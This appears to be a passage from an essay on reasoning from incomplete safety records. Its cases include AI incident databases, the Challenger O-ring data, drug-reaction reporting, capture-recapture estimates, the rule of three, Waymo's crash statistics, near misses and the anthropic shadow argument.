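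There is some evidence that real databases have filters like this one. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, acknowledges that the databases rely on media coverage and over-represent incidents from large, English-speaking companies. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that six companies (Tesla, Facebook, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Cruise) had deployed the systems involved in 156 of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of May 2024. Fame could explain this concentration, but most of these companies also have a great many users. In drug safety, *Analysis of Factors Associated with Hiccups Using the FAERS Database* notes that people report severe reactions more often than mild ones.

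It is harder to check whether these filters have created a false link between fame and mildness. Agarwal and Nene found that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar public collection, contain too little information to judge how severe each incident was.

### The missing shuttle flights

A filter can also hide a real cause. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets. These joints were sealed with rubber O-rings, which stiffen in the cold and take longer to seal. The night before the launch, staff from NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, discussed for hours whether it was safe to launch at the forecast temperature of 31°F.

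The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the managers had looked for a link between temperature and O-ring damage only among the flights with damage. The table also includes the flights without damage. It is based on data from a later statistical analysis, as reported in Hancock's *Case Study* (2020).

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without damage |
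|---|---|---|
| 53°F | 1 (three O-rings) | 0 |
| 57°F | 1 | 0 |
| 58°F | 1 | 0 |
| 63°F | 1 | 0 |
| 66–69°F | 0 | 6 |
| 70°F | 2 | 2 |
| 72–73°F | 0 | 2 |
| 75°F | 1 (two O-rings) | 1 |
| 76–81°F | 0 | 5 |

The seven damaged flights took place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and the two with the most damage were at opposite ends of that range. From these flights alone, temperature seems irrelevant. When Hancock fitted a straight line to the seven, the p-value was 0.57, meaning that a trend at least this strong would appear by chance more than half the time. With all 23 flights, the p-value was 0.005.

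Including the undamaged flights shows the link between cold and damage, because all of them were warm. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 19 at higher temperatures. (The Commission counted one more warm flight, so its figure is three of 20.) If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about one in 250.

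In the later analysis, published in 1989, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure, and that waiting until it was 60°F would have cut this to around 2%. Cherry, who reprints the introduction to their analysis in *Challenger*, wonders whether people would have read the original plot correctly if the flight at 75°F had damaged one O-ring instead of two.

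Dixon's *The Challenger Space Shuttle Disaster* gives a far higher figure, 99.98% at 29°F, but that is the chance of any O-ring damage, and all seven damaged flights had returned safely. Both estimates also go well beyond the data, because no shuttle had flown with joints colder than 53°F. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008) call this an "enormous extrapolation" in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*. The flight records are good evidence that cold made damage more likely, but much weaker evidence of how likely a disaster was at 31°F.

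Many accounts blame the engineers. Edward Tufte, an expert on displaying data, argued that nobody would have dared to launch Challenger if they had plotted damage against temperature for every flight. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, reply that the engineers did recommend against launching, but their managers overruled them after NASA asked the company to reconsider. They add that the engineers had tried to get the temperatures for all earlier launches but didn't have them. Boisjoly had his own reputation to defend, but the Commission also found that the company recommended the launch against its engineers' views. The Commission found that a careful analysis would have revealed the link between temperature and damage. That is compatible with this account, because the engineers who wanted to do the analysis may have lacked the data.

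AI incident databases contain only the cases in which something went wrong. Suppose that 5% of chatbot conversations are long, and that a long conversation is 19 times as likely as a short one to end in harm. Half of the harmful conversations will then be short, because 95% of all conversations are short. Someone who read only the incident reports would see no sign that length matters. To find the link, they would also need a sample of conversations in which nothing went wrong.

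### What child-safety incidents say about model tests

In October 2026, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* used incident data to draw a conclusion about model testing. Its researchers gave each of their 1,331 incidents involving children a code for the main thing that had gone wrong:

| Kind of failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, organisational and human factors | 779 | 59% |
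| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

The paper concludes that tests of models are necessary but cannot by themselves predict the kinds of harm most often reported. The counts don't support the further inference that model failures cause little of the harm to children and that developers should therefore spend less on testing models.

One reason is that a fault which testers find and fix before release never becomes an incident. The 196 model failures are the ones that got through. If testing had caught 90% of the model faults that would have led to an incident, then without testing there would have been 1,960 such incidents, and they would have made up 63% of the total instead of 15%. If testing had caught none, there would have been 196 with or without it. The database would look the same in both cases, so it can't show whether testing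 prevented most of these incidents or none. The 779 deployment failures also exclude problems that schools and companies caught before they launched a product.

Mistakes that workers catch and correct can go unreported even where staff are good at reporting near misses. Staff at one such workplace, a Dutch chemical plant, filed about two reports a day. Van der Schaaf and Kanse (2004), in *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, asked the operators on one shift to keep confidential diaries for 15 working days. In these, 21 operators described 33 mistakes that they had made and then corrected. They would have reported only three, although they judged that the mistakes could have had consequences as serious as those of the incidents that staff usually reported. None mentioned fear or shame. Their more common reasons for not reporting were that they had fully corrected the mistake or that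 it had no lasting consequences.

The study was small, and an operator who corrects a slip is in a different position from a company that fixes a model. But the operators had a reporting system meant for near misses and still left out most of theirs. AI developers have even less reason to file reports in a public incident database about faults they fixed before release.

The counts also depend on the coding rule, which gave each incident only one code, for the failure closest to the harm, even when several contributed. In one case, an AI system at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The researchers coded this as a model failure, and noted but did not count the lack of any human check before the police response. In other cases, the rule leaves out a model fault that contributed to a deployment failure. If model faults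 also contributed to a third of the 1,135 incidents with other codes, they would have played a part in 43% of all incidents.

Even the boundary between a model failure and a deployment failure is debatable. The most common code in the study, with 398 incidents, is "violation of contextual norms", which the researchers count as a deployment failure. One example is Snap's chatbot, My AI, which discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. A test in which the model talks to a simulated 13-year-old could have found that problem. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar category, along with hallucination, from a list of engineering failures. If the 398 incidents counted as model failures, the order of the two groups would reverse, with 594 incidents (45%) in the model group and 381 (29%) in the deployment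 group.

Li and colleagues also provide a partial check on the result. They coded 499 incidents involving generative AI, recorded every failure that applied instead of only one, and left out the OECD's largely automated monitor, which supplied 1,143 of the 1,331 incidents involving children. They still found that most incidents came from the way people used the systems, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the one-code rule or the OECD's data. But both studies contain only failures that got past any testing before release and were then reported, so their agreement doesn't show how many failures testing prevents.

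The child-safety study is careful about much of this. It says that its figures describe reported incidents, not how common each harm is, and that one product can generate many incidents. It makes no causal claims. Two coders independently coded a sample of 150 incidents. Before they settled their disagreements, their agreement on the type of failure was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, so the study treats every finding about failure types as provisional.

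That caveat may be slightly too strict for the four totals in the table. Agreement was lowest on whether an incident violated contextual norms or broke a rule, and on whether a use was improper or malicious. The first two codes are both in the deployment group and the other two are both in the misuse group, so confusing the codes within either pair doesn't change the totals.

The conclusion's claim that testing models isn't enough holds up best, because a few well-documented cases can establish it. Students at a Spanish school used an AI app to create humiliating fake images of classmates who had never used the app, so testing how it treats its users would not have protected them. The researchers also point out that safety tests usually judge one reply at a time, but a child can become dependent on a chatbot over weeks without any single reply breaking a rule.

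The paper also says that a model can "pass every benchmark" and still cause severe harm. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't record whether any of the models had passed a safety test, so the 779 incidents aren't evidence for it. The data also provide no good support for the claim that model failures are a minor cause of harm to children.

### How drug-safety analysts compare reports

Drug-safety analysts have long worked with reports of this kind. In the United States, patients, doctors and companies report suspected drug reactions to FAERS, a Food and Drug Administration database. People who take a drug without trouble don't appear in it. Analysts can't calculate how often a reaction occurs because they don't know how many people take each drug, as *Characterization of Antineoplastic Agents Inducing Taste and Smell Disorders* explains. Many reactions also go unreported. According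 to *Reported drug spectrum and disproportionality signals for malignant neoplasm progression in FAERS*, people may report only 5–10% of serious ones.

To get around this, analysts compare the reports on one drug with the reports on all the others. Here is an invented example:

| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 40 | 960 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 |

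The reporting odds ratio is the odds that a report on drug A concerns liver injury, divided by the same odds for the other drugs:

*(40 / 960) / (1,000 / 99,000) = 4.1*

Liver injury therefore makes up an unusually large share of the reports about drug A. *Potential protective role of GLP-1 receptor agonists for lithium-induced nephrotoxicity* uses common thresholds for deciding when such a result is worth following up: more than two reports, a ratio above 2, and a standard test statistic above 4. A result that meets these conditions is called a signal, and is a reason to investigate rather than proof that the drug caused the harm.

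The ratio is useful because many reporting biases cancel out. Suppose doctors report every kind of reaction to drug A twice as readily as reactions to other drugs, perhaps because drug A is new. This doubles both numbers in the first row and leaves the ratio unchanged. If they report liver injury five times as readily as other reactions, whatever the drug, this multiplies both numbers in the first column by five, and the ratio is still 4.1. In both cases the selection odds ratio is 1.

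The biases don't cancel if reporting depends on the combination of drug and reaction. If newspapers warn that drug A may damage the liver, doctors might report twice as many of those cases, and the ratio would rise to 8.3 even though the drug is no more dangerous. Analysts call this notoriety bias. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* gives the example of heart failure in people taking DPP-4 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, but notes that recent studies suggest the bias matters less for detecting signals than people once thought. Analysts can compare the ratio before and after the publicity to see how much effect it had.

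Publicity about one drug can also increase reports about similar drugs, which is known as the ripple effect. After cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug, was withdrawn, reports of muscle breakdown increased among people taking other statins. *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems* describes another distortion, the Weber effect, as a rise in reports during a drug's first two years on the market, followed by a decline. This effect cancels out if reports of every reaction rise and fall together, but not if doctors are especially alert to one reaction while the drug is new.

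Masking makes a drug look safer than it is. Suppose another drug is notorious for liver injury and adds 3,000 reports of it to the comparison group. The ratio for drug A then falls from 4.1 to 1.0, and the signal disappears although nothing about drug A has changed.

Analysts can test for masking by changing the comparison group. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* did this for methylphenidate, which accounted for 51% of the reports in its group of drugs and could have hidden signals for itself and the others. Methylphenidate still showed no strong signal when compared with all drugs given to children, so masking probably does not explain its good record. According to the same study, serious masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects reactions that people rarely report.

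It is less clear how well signals match real risks. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* describes a comparison of 15 drug reactions in which stronger signals went with higher risks in observational studies. But the researchers had chosen reactions that already had enough evidence to justify action by European regulators, so the comparison provides little evidence about how often a new signal is a false alarm.

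Analysts could calculate the same ratio for AI incidents, for example to find out whether self-harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one chatbot. But the method would fail in the example with famous developers, where the reporting odds ratio for severity is 0.024 and the true odds ratio is 1. The biases cancel only if fame and severity each multiply an incident's chance of being recorded by a fixed factor. That is unlikely in news-based databases, because either one can be enough reason for a journalist to write about an incident.

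### Estimating the incidents that nobody recorded

Researchers can use the overlap between two databases to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, and later see how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose there are really 10,000 AI incidents, and that one database lists 1,000 of them and another lists 500. If the two lists are independent, the first will contain 10% of the incidents in the second, just as it contains 10% of all incidents, so the overlap will be about 50. An analyst who doesn't know the true total can work backwards:

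*estimated total = (size of first list × size of second list) / overlap*

This gives (1,000 × 500) / 50, or 10,000.

If both databases rely on the same news sources, they will tend to list the same incidents. If this raises the overlap to 250 incidents, the estimated total falls to 2,000. Together the databases list 1,250 different incidents, so the analyst would think they cover 63% of the total when they cover only 12.5%.

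Suppose newspapers cover only 2,000 of the 10,000 incidents, and the databases choose independently from those, one listing half and the other a quarter. The expected overlap is 2,000 × 0.5 × 0.25, or exactly 250. The formula's estimate of 2,000 is therefore correct for incidents that made the news, but the other 8,000 had no chance of getting into either database, so the overlap contains no information about them.

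Smaller differences in publicity have a similar effect. Some incidents are easier to notice than others, so the two lists overlap more than they would if all incidents were equally easy to notice, just as separately written programs failed together on the hardest inputs.

Real AI incident databases are not independent. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC as drawing mainly on news and trade media. Agarwal and Nene report that by May 2024 The Guardian had supplied 143 of the reports in the AI Incident Database, and The Verge and The New York Times more than 90 each.

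Incidents also pass directly from one database to the other. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the AI Incident Database's 657 incidents. Even a little copying can noticeably lower the estimate when the true overlap is small. If 25 of the 500 incidents on the second list were copied from the first, and the rest were independent, the overlap would rise from 50 to about 73 and the estimate would fall from 10,000 to about 6,900.

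Other errors push the estimate up, such as failing to recognise that two entries describe the same incident. If the analyst spotted only half of the 50 matches, the estimate would double to 20,000. Matching is difficult with AI databases. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database sometimes groups closely related events under one title. Agarwal and Nene found that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC have only six data fields in common.

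Researchers also tend to discard the information the method needs. The child-safety study drew on three databases but excluded duplicates, which is sensible when counting incidents. As a result, readers can't tell from its published totals of 1,143, 141 and 47 how much the databases overlapped.

The method may work better where people can design the lists, as with logs of AI agents' actions. A company can choose logging systems that fail for different reasons, but nobody can make two incident databases draw on unrelated sources. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the method to incomplete logs and sets out six conditions for using it. The paper's data are all synthetic, so it doesn't show how often real logs meet the conditions.

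For public incident databases, an overlap estimate is more useful as a minimum than as a best guess. Shared sources and copying both make it too low, so if analysts match the entries accurately, the true number of incidents is probably higher. It could be five times higher, as in the example, or more, but analysts can't tell from the two lists alone how much higher it is.

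## What a record without disasters shows

An overlap estimate needs some incidents on the lists. For the worst harms there may be none, and people then have to decide how reassuring a clean record is.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has completed n runs without a failure, the runs are independent, and each has the same unknown probability p of failing. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a record this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

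*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 1,000 clean runs the limit is 0.3%, so a system that fails about 3,000 times in a million uses could still have produced this record. One failure among the n runs raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. But the limit doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below it, because that chance depends on how often similar systems fail. Suppose 99% of systems of some kind fail in 0.5% of runs and the other 1% never fail. Systems of the first type get through 1,000 runs without failing only 0.7% of the time, but they are so common that they make up 40% of the systems with a clean record, and their failure rate is above the 0.3% limit.

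### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian analysis takes this into account, but it normally requires a full prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate before testing begins. Engineers can rarely justify a prior in such detail, and one chosen for mathematical convenience can determine the result. To avoid this problem, Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference for safety-critical software. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then take the most pessimistic result from all the priors that fit those beliefs.

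For a simple case, suppose that assessors have confidence θ, based on the design and how thoroughly engineers have verified it, that the system will never fail. They say nothing about how bad it is otherwise. The worst prior puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate, y. After n clean runs, the chance that the next run fails is

*(1 − θ) y (1 − y)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − y)ⁿ]*

A very high y would almost certainly have caused a failure already, and a very low y does little harm. The worst value is in between, usually a little above 1/n. For 1,000 clean runs the results are:

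| Confidence beforehand that the system never fails | Worst-case chance that the next run fails |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,100 in a million |
| 50% | 280 in a million |
| 90% | 39 in a million |
| 99% | 4 in a million |

These are average chances of failure, not 95% limits, so they aren't directly comparable with the 3,000 in a million above. Earlier evidence that raises confidence from 50% to 99% lowers the figure by a factor of about 75, and testing alone would need roughly 75,000 clean runs to achieve the same reduction. If the assessors have no prior confidence, the method gives no useful limit, because one of the permitted priors is certainty that the system fails in, say, 20% of runs.

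Assessors might claim 90% confidence that a complicated system fails at most ten times in a million runs, since few people would claim that it never fails. The worst-case probability that the next run fails is then 49 in a million after 1,000 clean runs. After a million clean runs it is still ten in a million, because the assessors never claimed that the rate might be lower.

Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (2020). They found that prior knowledge helps a great deal if the design justifies strong confidence in the car's safety before road tests start. They also warned that some assumptions that look cautious can make the final estimate too optimistic. Prior confidence is hard to justify for AI systems built by machine learning, because most established ways of verifying software don't work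 on them.

### Waymo's 270 million miles

Both methods assume that future runs will be like past ones. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 clean runs took place in ordinary conditions and ten in unusual ones. Ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% in unusual conditions. If those conditions later make up half of all use, the overall failure rate could reach about 13%, more than 40 times the upper limit calculated from all 1,000 runs.

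Waymo has one of the largest safety records of any AI system in public use. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June. Luck can't explain the difference over that many miles, so the main question is whether the human drivers are comparable.

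Crash rates for Waymo's cars and human drivers need some adjustment before they can be compared, because the crashes are recorded differently. Waymo must report even many minor crashes to the federal regulator, while a human driver's crash is usually counted only if the police write a report. People also drive on rural roads and freeways, where crash rates differ from those in cities. In the method published with earlier comparisons, Waymo's researchers used human crashes from the same areas and left out freeways. They also gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most, and raised the human figures to allow for crashes the police never recorded.

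That last adjustment relied on a government estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If the latest comparison uses the same adjustment, removing it would reduce the 82% to about 74%, so the conclusion would still hold.

The record is much weaker evidence about deaths, which are far rarer than injuries. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than American drivers. The figure follows from the rule of three and a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Even if nobody had died, 270 million miles would fall just short of that threshold.

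The record also provides little evidence about conditions that the cars seldom met. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept its cars running on city streets. Treating the two kinds of road differently is reasonable, since the record comes largely from city streets. The freeway incidents don't change the 82% figure, because nobody was hurt.

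### Close calls that look like successes

Close calls can be valuable evidence. Suppose two systems have each completed 1,000 runs without a disaster. The first had no close calls. The second had ten, each with a one in ten chance of becoming a disaster. At that rate, the second system would average about one disaster per 1,000 runs, and it had only a 35% chance of completing its runs without one. Counting only disasters would make the two systems look equally safe.

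People often make the same mistake. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines near misses as successes in which chance played a critical part in averting failure. In the paper's first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure.

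The second set of experiments tested whether near misses change what people do next. Participants managed the daily operations of a simulated Mars rover and could look up estimates of possible damage to its wheels. Everyone received data about past failures, but Dillon and Tinsley gave only one group a paragraph describing near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

Some of this could be rational. If the chance of failure is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, the average is 30%. Surviving one hazard makes the lower figure more likely, and the average falls to 24%. But Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this kind of Bayesian updating wasn't the main explanation. People felt safer after learning of near misses, without necessarily believing that failure had become less likely.

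Later work by the same researchers found a similar pattern with hurricanes. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011), members of the public who had experienced a near miss chose less flood insurance than others, and some chose none. Experts in risk analysis and natural disasters also chose less after a near miss, which suggests that training in risk doesn't remove the effect. People who had experienced a near miss were also less willing to evacuate when another hurricane threatened. Sundali, Safford and Croson (2012), in *The impact of near-miss events on betting behavior*, quote the researchers' explanation that people "simply felt differently about the initial probabilities that were given".

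Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) quotes another paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, which found that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. The shuttle flights with damaged O-rings before Challenger were easy to see that way because they had all landed safely.

Other near misses are associated with greater caution. In a survey of agricultural students in Ireland, *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, 106 students, about a quarter of the sample, had had a close call on a farm in the past year. Between 78% and 91% of them, depending on the hazard, reported a higher perception of risk, and the association was statistically significant. The survey can't show that the close calls made students more cautious, because students who do more dangerous work may have more close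 calls and also know more about the dangers. But a student who narrowly escaped injury by a tractor may well see the incident as a disaster that nearly happened, whereas a homeowner whose house stayed dry may see no sign of danger. Organisations can't count on near misses to make people more or less cautious, so it is safer to record them and estimate how often they would have ended badly.

### The anthropic shadow

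Some catastrophes, unlike hurricanes, would leave nobody to examine the record. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who estimate the risk of such catastrophes from history will therefore underestimate it.

Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, such as a huge volcanic eruption. It happens with probability P, and if it does, humanity survives with probability Q. Suppose P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1. Out of 1,000 worlds like ours, 500 have no eruption and all of these still have people. The other 500 have one, and people survive in 50 of them. Of the 550 worlds where anyone can look back, only 50 have an eruption in their past, or 9%. In symbols,

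*P(catastrophe in the past | survival) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11*

The true probability is 5.5 times as high as this. Ćirković and colleagues call the ratio the overconfidence parameter. It grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and they conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

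The argument applies most strongly to hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, that are still uncertain, and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Ćirković and colleagues' main examples are asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares. They argue that the absence of a crater from a 100-kilometre object in the past million years doesn't show that such impacts are rare, because no one would have survived to find the crater. They list AI among human-made risks but concentrate on natural ones, and note that the distant past usually offers little information about human-made ones.

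Some hazards can be studied using other evidence. Astronomers can look directly for dangerous asteroids and estimate how often stars explode by observing other galaxies. This evidence doesn't depend on what happened on Earth, so the shadow affects it less.

The most extreme example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy the Earth and everything else it reached. Some people feared that particle accelerators might set it off. The physicists Hut and Rees replied that cosmic rays produce collisions far more energetic than any accelerator can, and that the Earth and Moon have survived them for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues say this survival should not reassure us. Nobody survives vacuum decay, so however common it is, observers will always find themselves on a planet it hasn't reached.

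### Thomas's reply

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the 9% figure but denies that it supports the conclusion. The figure applies when survivors already know the eruption rate and want to work out how many past eruptions they should expect to find. Scientists instead have to estimate the rate from the eruptions they can count.

Thomas describes a man called Jack whose ancestors lived through many periods, each with an unknown chance P of an eruption. Jack knows that each eruption had a 90% chance of ending all life. He finds from the geological record that eruptions occurred in some fraction f of the periods. Thomas says Jack should conclude that P is close to f, just as he would after counting heads in a long series of coin flips.

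Suppose one eruption occurred in 11 periods and it wasn't fatal. Jack is choosing between an eruption rate of 1/11, which matches the record, and 1/2, the rate in Ćirković and colleagues' example.

| Evidence | Probability if the rate is 1/11 | Probability if the rate is 1/2 | Which rate it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| Given survival, there was exactly one eruption | 9.9% | 39% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
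| Both together | 3.9% | 0.054% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. Among worlds with survivors, a single eruption fits the higher rate better. But survival is much stronger evidence for the lower rate. Combining the two gives 72 to 1, the same result Jack would get by counting harmless eruptions. Thomas calls the anthropic shadow argument a form of base-rate neglect because it leaves out what survival shows about the rate before anyone counts eruptions.

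The original paper's own mathematics points the same way. In its more general model, N disasters could have happened, each with probability α, and each disaster that happens is lethal with probability β. The probability that an observer exists and finds k past disasters is proportional to

*αᵏ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ × (1 − β)ᵏ*

The last factor, the chance of surviving k disasters, doesn't contain α, so it doesn't affect which value of α fits best once k is known. The rest is the ordinary formula for coin flips, and the best-fitting α is k/N, the observed frequency. Ćirković and colleagues are right that observers are more common in safer worlds, but it doesn't follow that the observed frequency is too low.

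### The angler again

The anthropic shadow seems plausible partly because of cases like Bostrom's angler. The angler's net lets small fish escape, so the catch is no evidence about whether small fish are rare. Jack couldn't have found a fatal eruption in his past, much as the angler couldn't have caught a small fish.

Thomas replies that the angler's case depends on an assumption about the net. Normally the size of the holes has nothing to do with the fish in the pond. But if someone designed the net to catch every fish there, the large holes would be strong evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though the angler still couldn't have caught one. The right conclusion depends on the evidence people have, not on whether they could have had different evidence.

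The same is true of survivorship bias. If one researcher looks for centenarians who follow a Mediterranean diet, finding that none of them has had a fatal heart attack shows nothing about the diet. If a second researcher had chosen the same people at random when they were young, and all of them had lived to 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Wald's missing bombers were like the first case because officers examined only planes that had returned. Thomas has to show that Jack is more like the second researcher than the first.

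### From a coin to a volcano

He does this by changing a coin-flipping case step by step until it becomes Jack's, and arguing that no step affects the conclusion.

First, Jacob flips a coin many times to learn how often it lands heads. His dog sometimes barks when she sees heads, but this time she stays silent throughout. Once Jacob has counted the heads, her silence gives him no further information about the coin, because the chance of silence depends only on how many heads there were. This step follows from probability theory alone and is hard to dispute.

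Next, Thomas replaces the coin with eruptions on Earth and Jacob with Jill, who lives on Mars and is in no danger. Jill could have learned that life on Earth had ended. Unlike the coin, eruptions affect how many people ever live. Thomas assumes that Jill should still match her confidence to known chances. For example, if she knew that an eruption had a 50% chance of happening, she should begin 50% confident that it would.

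Some philosophers would apply this rule to an imaginary earlier state, in which Jill doesn't yet know who she is. Learning "I am Jill" would then favour worlds with fewer people, because she had a better chance of being Jill in a smaller population. That would change her confidence in an eruption, so in general the rule can't hold both before and after she learns who she is. Thomas thinks it should hold afterwards, since otherwise even ordinary reasoning about coins would depend on how the result affects the number of people. He admits this will be controversial, and it is the most vulnerable premise in the argument.

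The final step replaces Jill with Jack. An eruption could have prevented Jack's existence but not Jill's, yet both can know the same facts about Earth, including that Jack exists. The only relevant difference is that one knows "I am Jack" and the other knows "I am Jill". Given the facts they share, being Jack and being Jill seem equally likely whatever the eruption rate is, so knowing which one you are can't be evidence about the rate. Someone who thinks the shadow affects Jack but not Jill would have to explain why being Jack gives him evidence about eruptions.

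### How old humanity and the universe are

Thomas applies the same reasoning to two other papers. One, by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), used the age of our species to estimate the natural risk of human extinction. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 67,000 per year. The paper found that our survival for this long would be about a million times more likely if the yearly risk were 1 in 100 million than if it were 1 in 14,000.

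The paper raises the concern that a species might take a very long time to become able to study its own history. If this took 200,000 years, every species that reached that point would find a past at least that long, whatever the risk. In the most extreme version of the paper's model, our survival so far would be no evidence about the risk. Thomas objects that this version takes for granted that humans survived long enough to become observers, when that survival is itself strong evidence of a low risk. Including that evidence in the calculation gives the original estimate again.

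The other paper, by Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), estimates the rate of events such as vacuum decay without using our survival as evidence. They reasoned that if these events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before one struck. The Earth formed relatively late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they calculated, with 95% confidence, that such events happen on average no more than once every 2.5 billion years in any one place.

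Thomas argues that Hut and Rees could have used survival directly. Our part of the universe has gone 13.7 billion years without such an event. Dividing by three gives an average interval of at least about 4.5 billion years, which is a stronger result and simpler to calculate. If Thomas is right, they were also entitled to count the survival of the Earth and Moon as evidence that accelerators are safe.

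### Surviving the Cold War

Jessica Taylor reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*. She criticises the view that surviving the Cold War is no evidence about the risk of nuclear war, since only survivors can ask about it. She tests that view against the two best-known theories of how people should reason about their own existence.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if chance had first picked a possible universe and then picked them at random from its inhabitants. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that universes with more people are more likely to be picked. The two can give very different answers. Suppose humanity is equally likely to have a billion members in total or a trillion, and you know that you are among the first billion. Under SSA, the smaller total is now 1,000 times as likely as the larger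 one, a conclusion known as the doomsday argument. Under SIA, the two totals are still equally likely.

In Taylor's example, a cold war leads to extinction 99% of the time if nuclear risk is high and 10% of the time if it is low. The two levels of risk are equally likely, and there is a 50% chance that a cold war happens. A billion people live before the war and, if humanity survives, another billion live after it. Someone finds that they were born after a cold war.

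Under SSA, the chance of high risk starts at 50%. Under SIA, it starts at 43.6%, because extinction makes high-risk worlds less populous on average. Learning that a cold war happened and ended peacefully leaves only the worlds that survived one. Among worlds that had a cold war, 1% of the high-risk ones and 90% of the low-risk ones survived, so survival is informative under both theories, and both give odds of 90 to 1 that the risk was low.

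This agreement depends partly on the surviving worlds having equal populations. If surviving low-risk worlds went on to have 1,000 times as many people in total as surviving high-risk ones, SIA would still give 90 to 1 for low risk, but for anyone who knew roughly how many people had lived before them, SSA would give about 11 to 1 for high risk. The SSA result is the doomsday argument again, not the anthropic shadow, because it comes from the number of people who live later rather than from the missing histories.

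Taylor also reports an objection from Michael Vassar that doesn't depend on either theory. Most nuclear wars would probably kill many people but not everyone, and the survivors would rebuild. So if we lived in a high-risk world, we should expect to find traces of past nuclear wars. A similar test is possible for any danger with survivable versions, because lesser disasters leave people alive to observe them even if the worst ones don't.

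### Where the dispute stands

The critics have the better case on the main question. The original argument uses how often survivors will find a catastrophe to decide how they should estimate its probability. The calculation with Jack's 11 periods shows why that step fails, and we can see this without settling every question about self-location. Toby Crisford had already questioned the argument in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, though he called himself extremely uncertain. Taylor usefully challenges defenders to state a rule of their own that also works in other cases.

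Thomas's premise that confidence should match known chances is open to challenge, and a different theory of self-location could still make survival less informative than he thinks. People also continue to use the idea of an anthropic shadow. In the discussion of akarlin's *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (2025), one commenter compared the idea to belief in magic, while others took it seriously.

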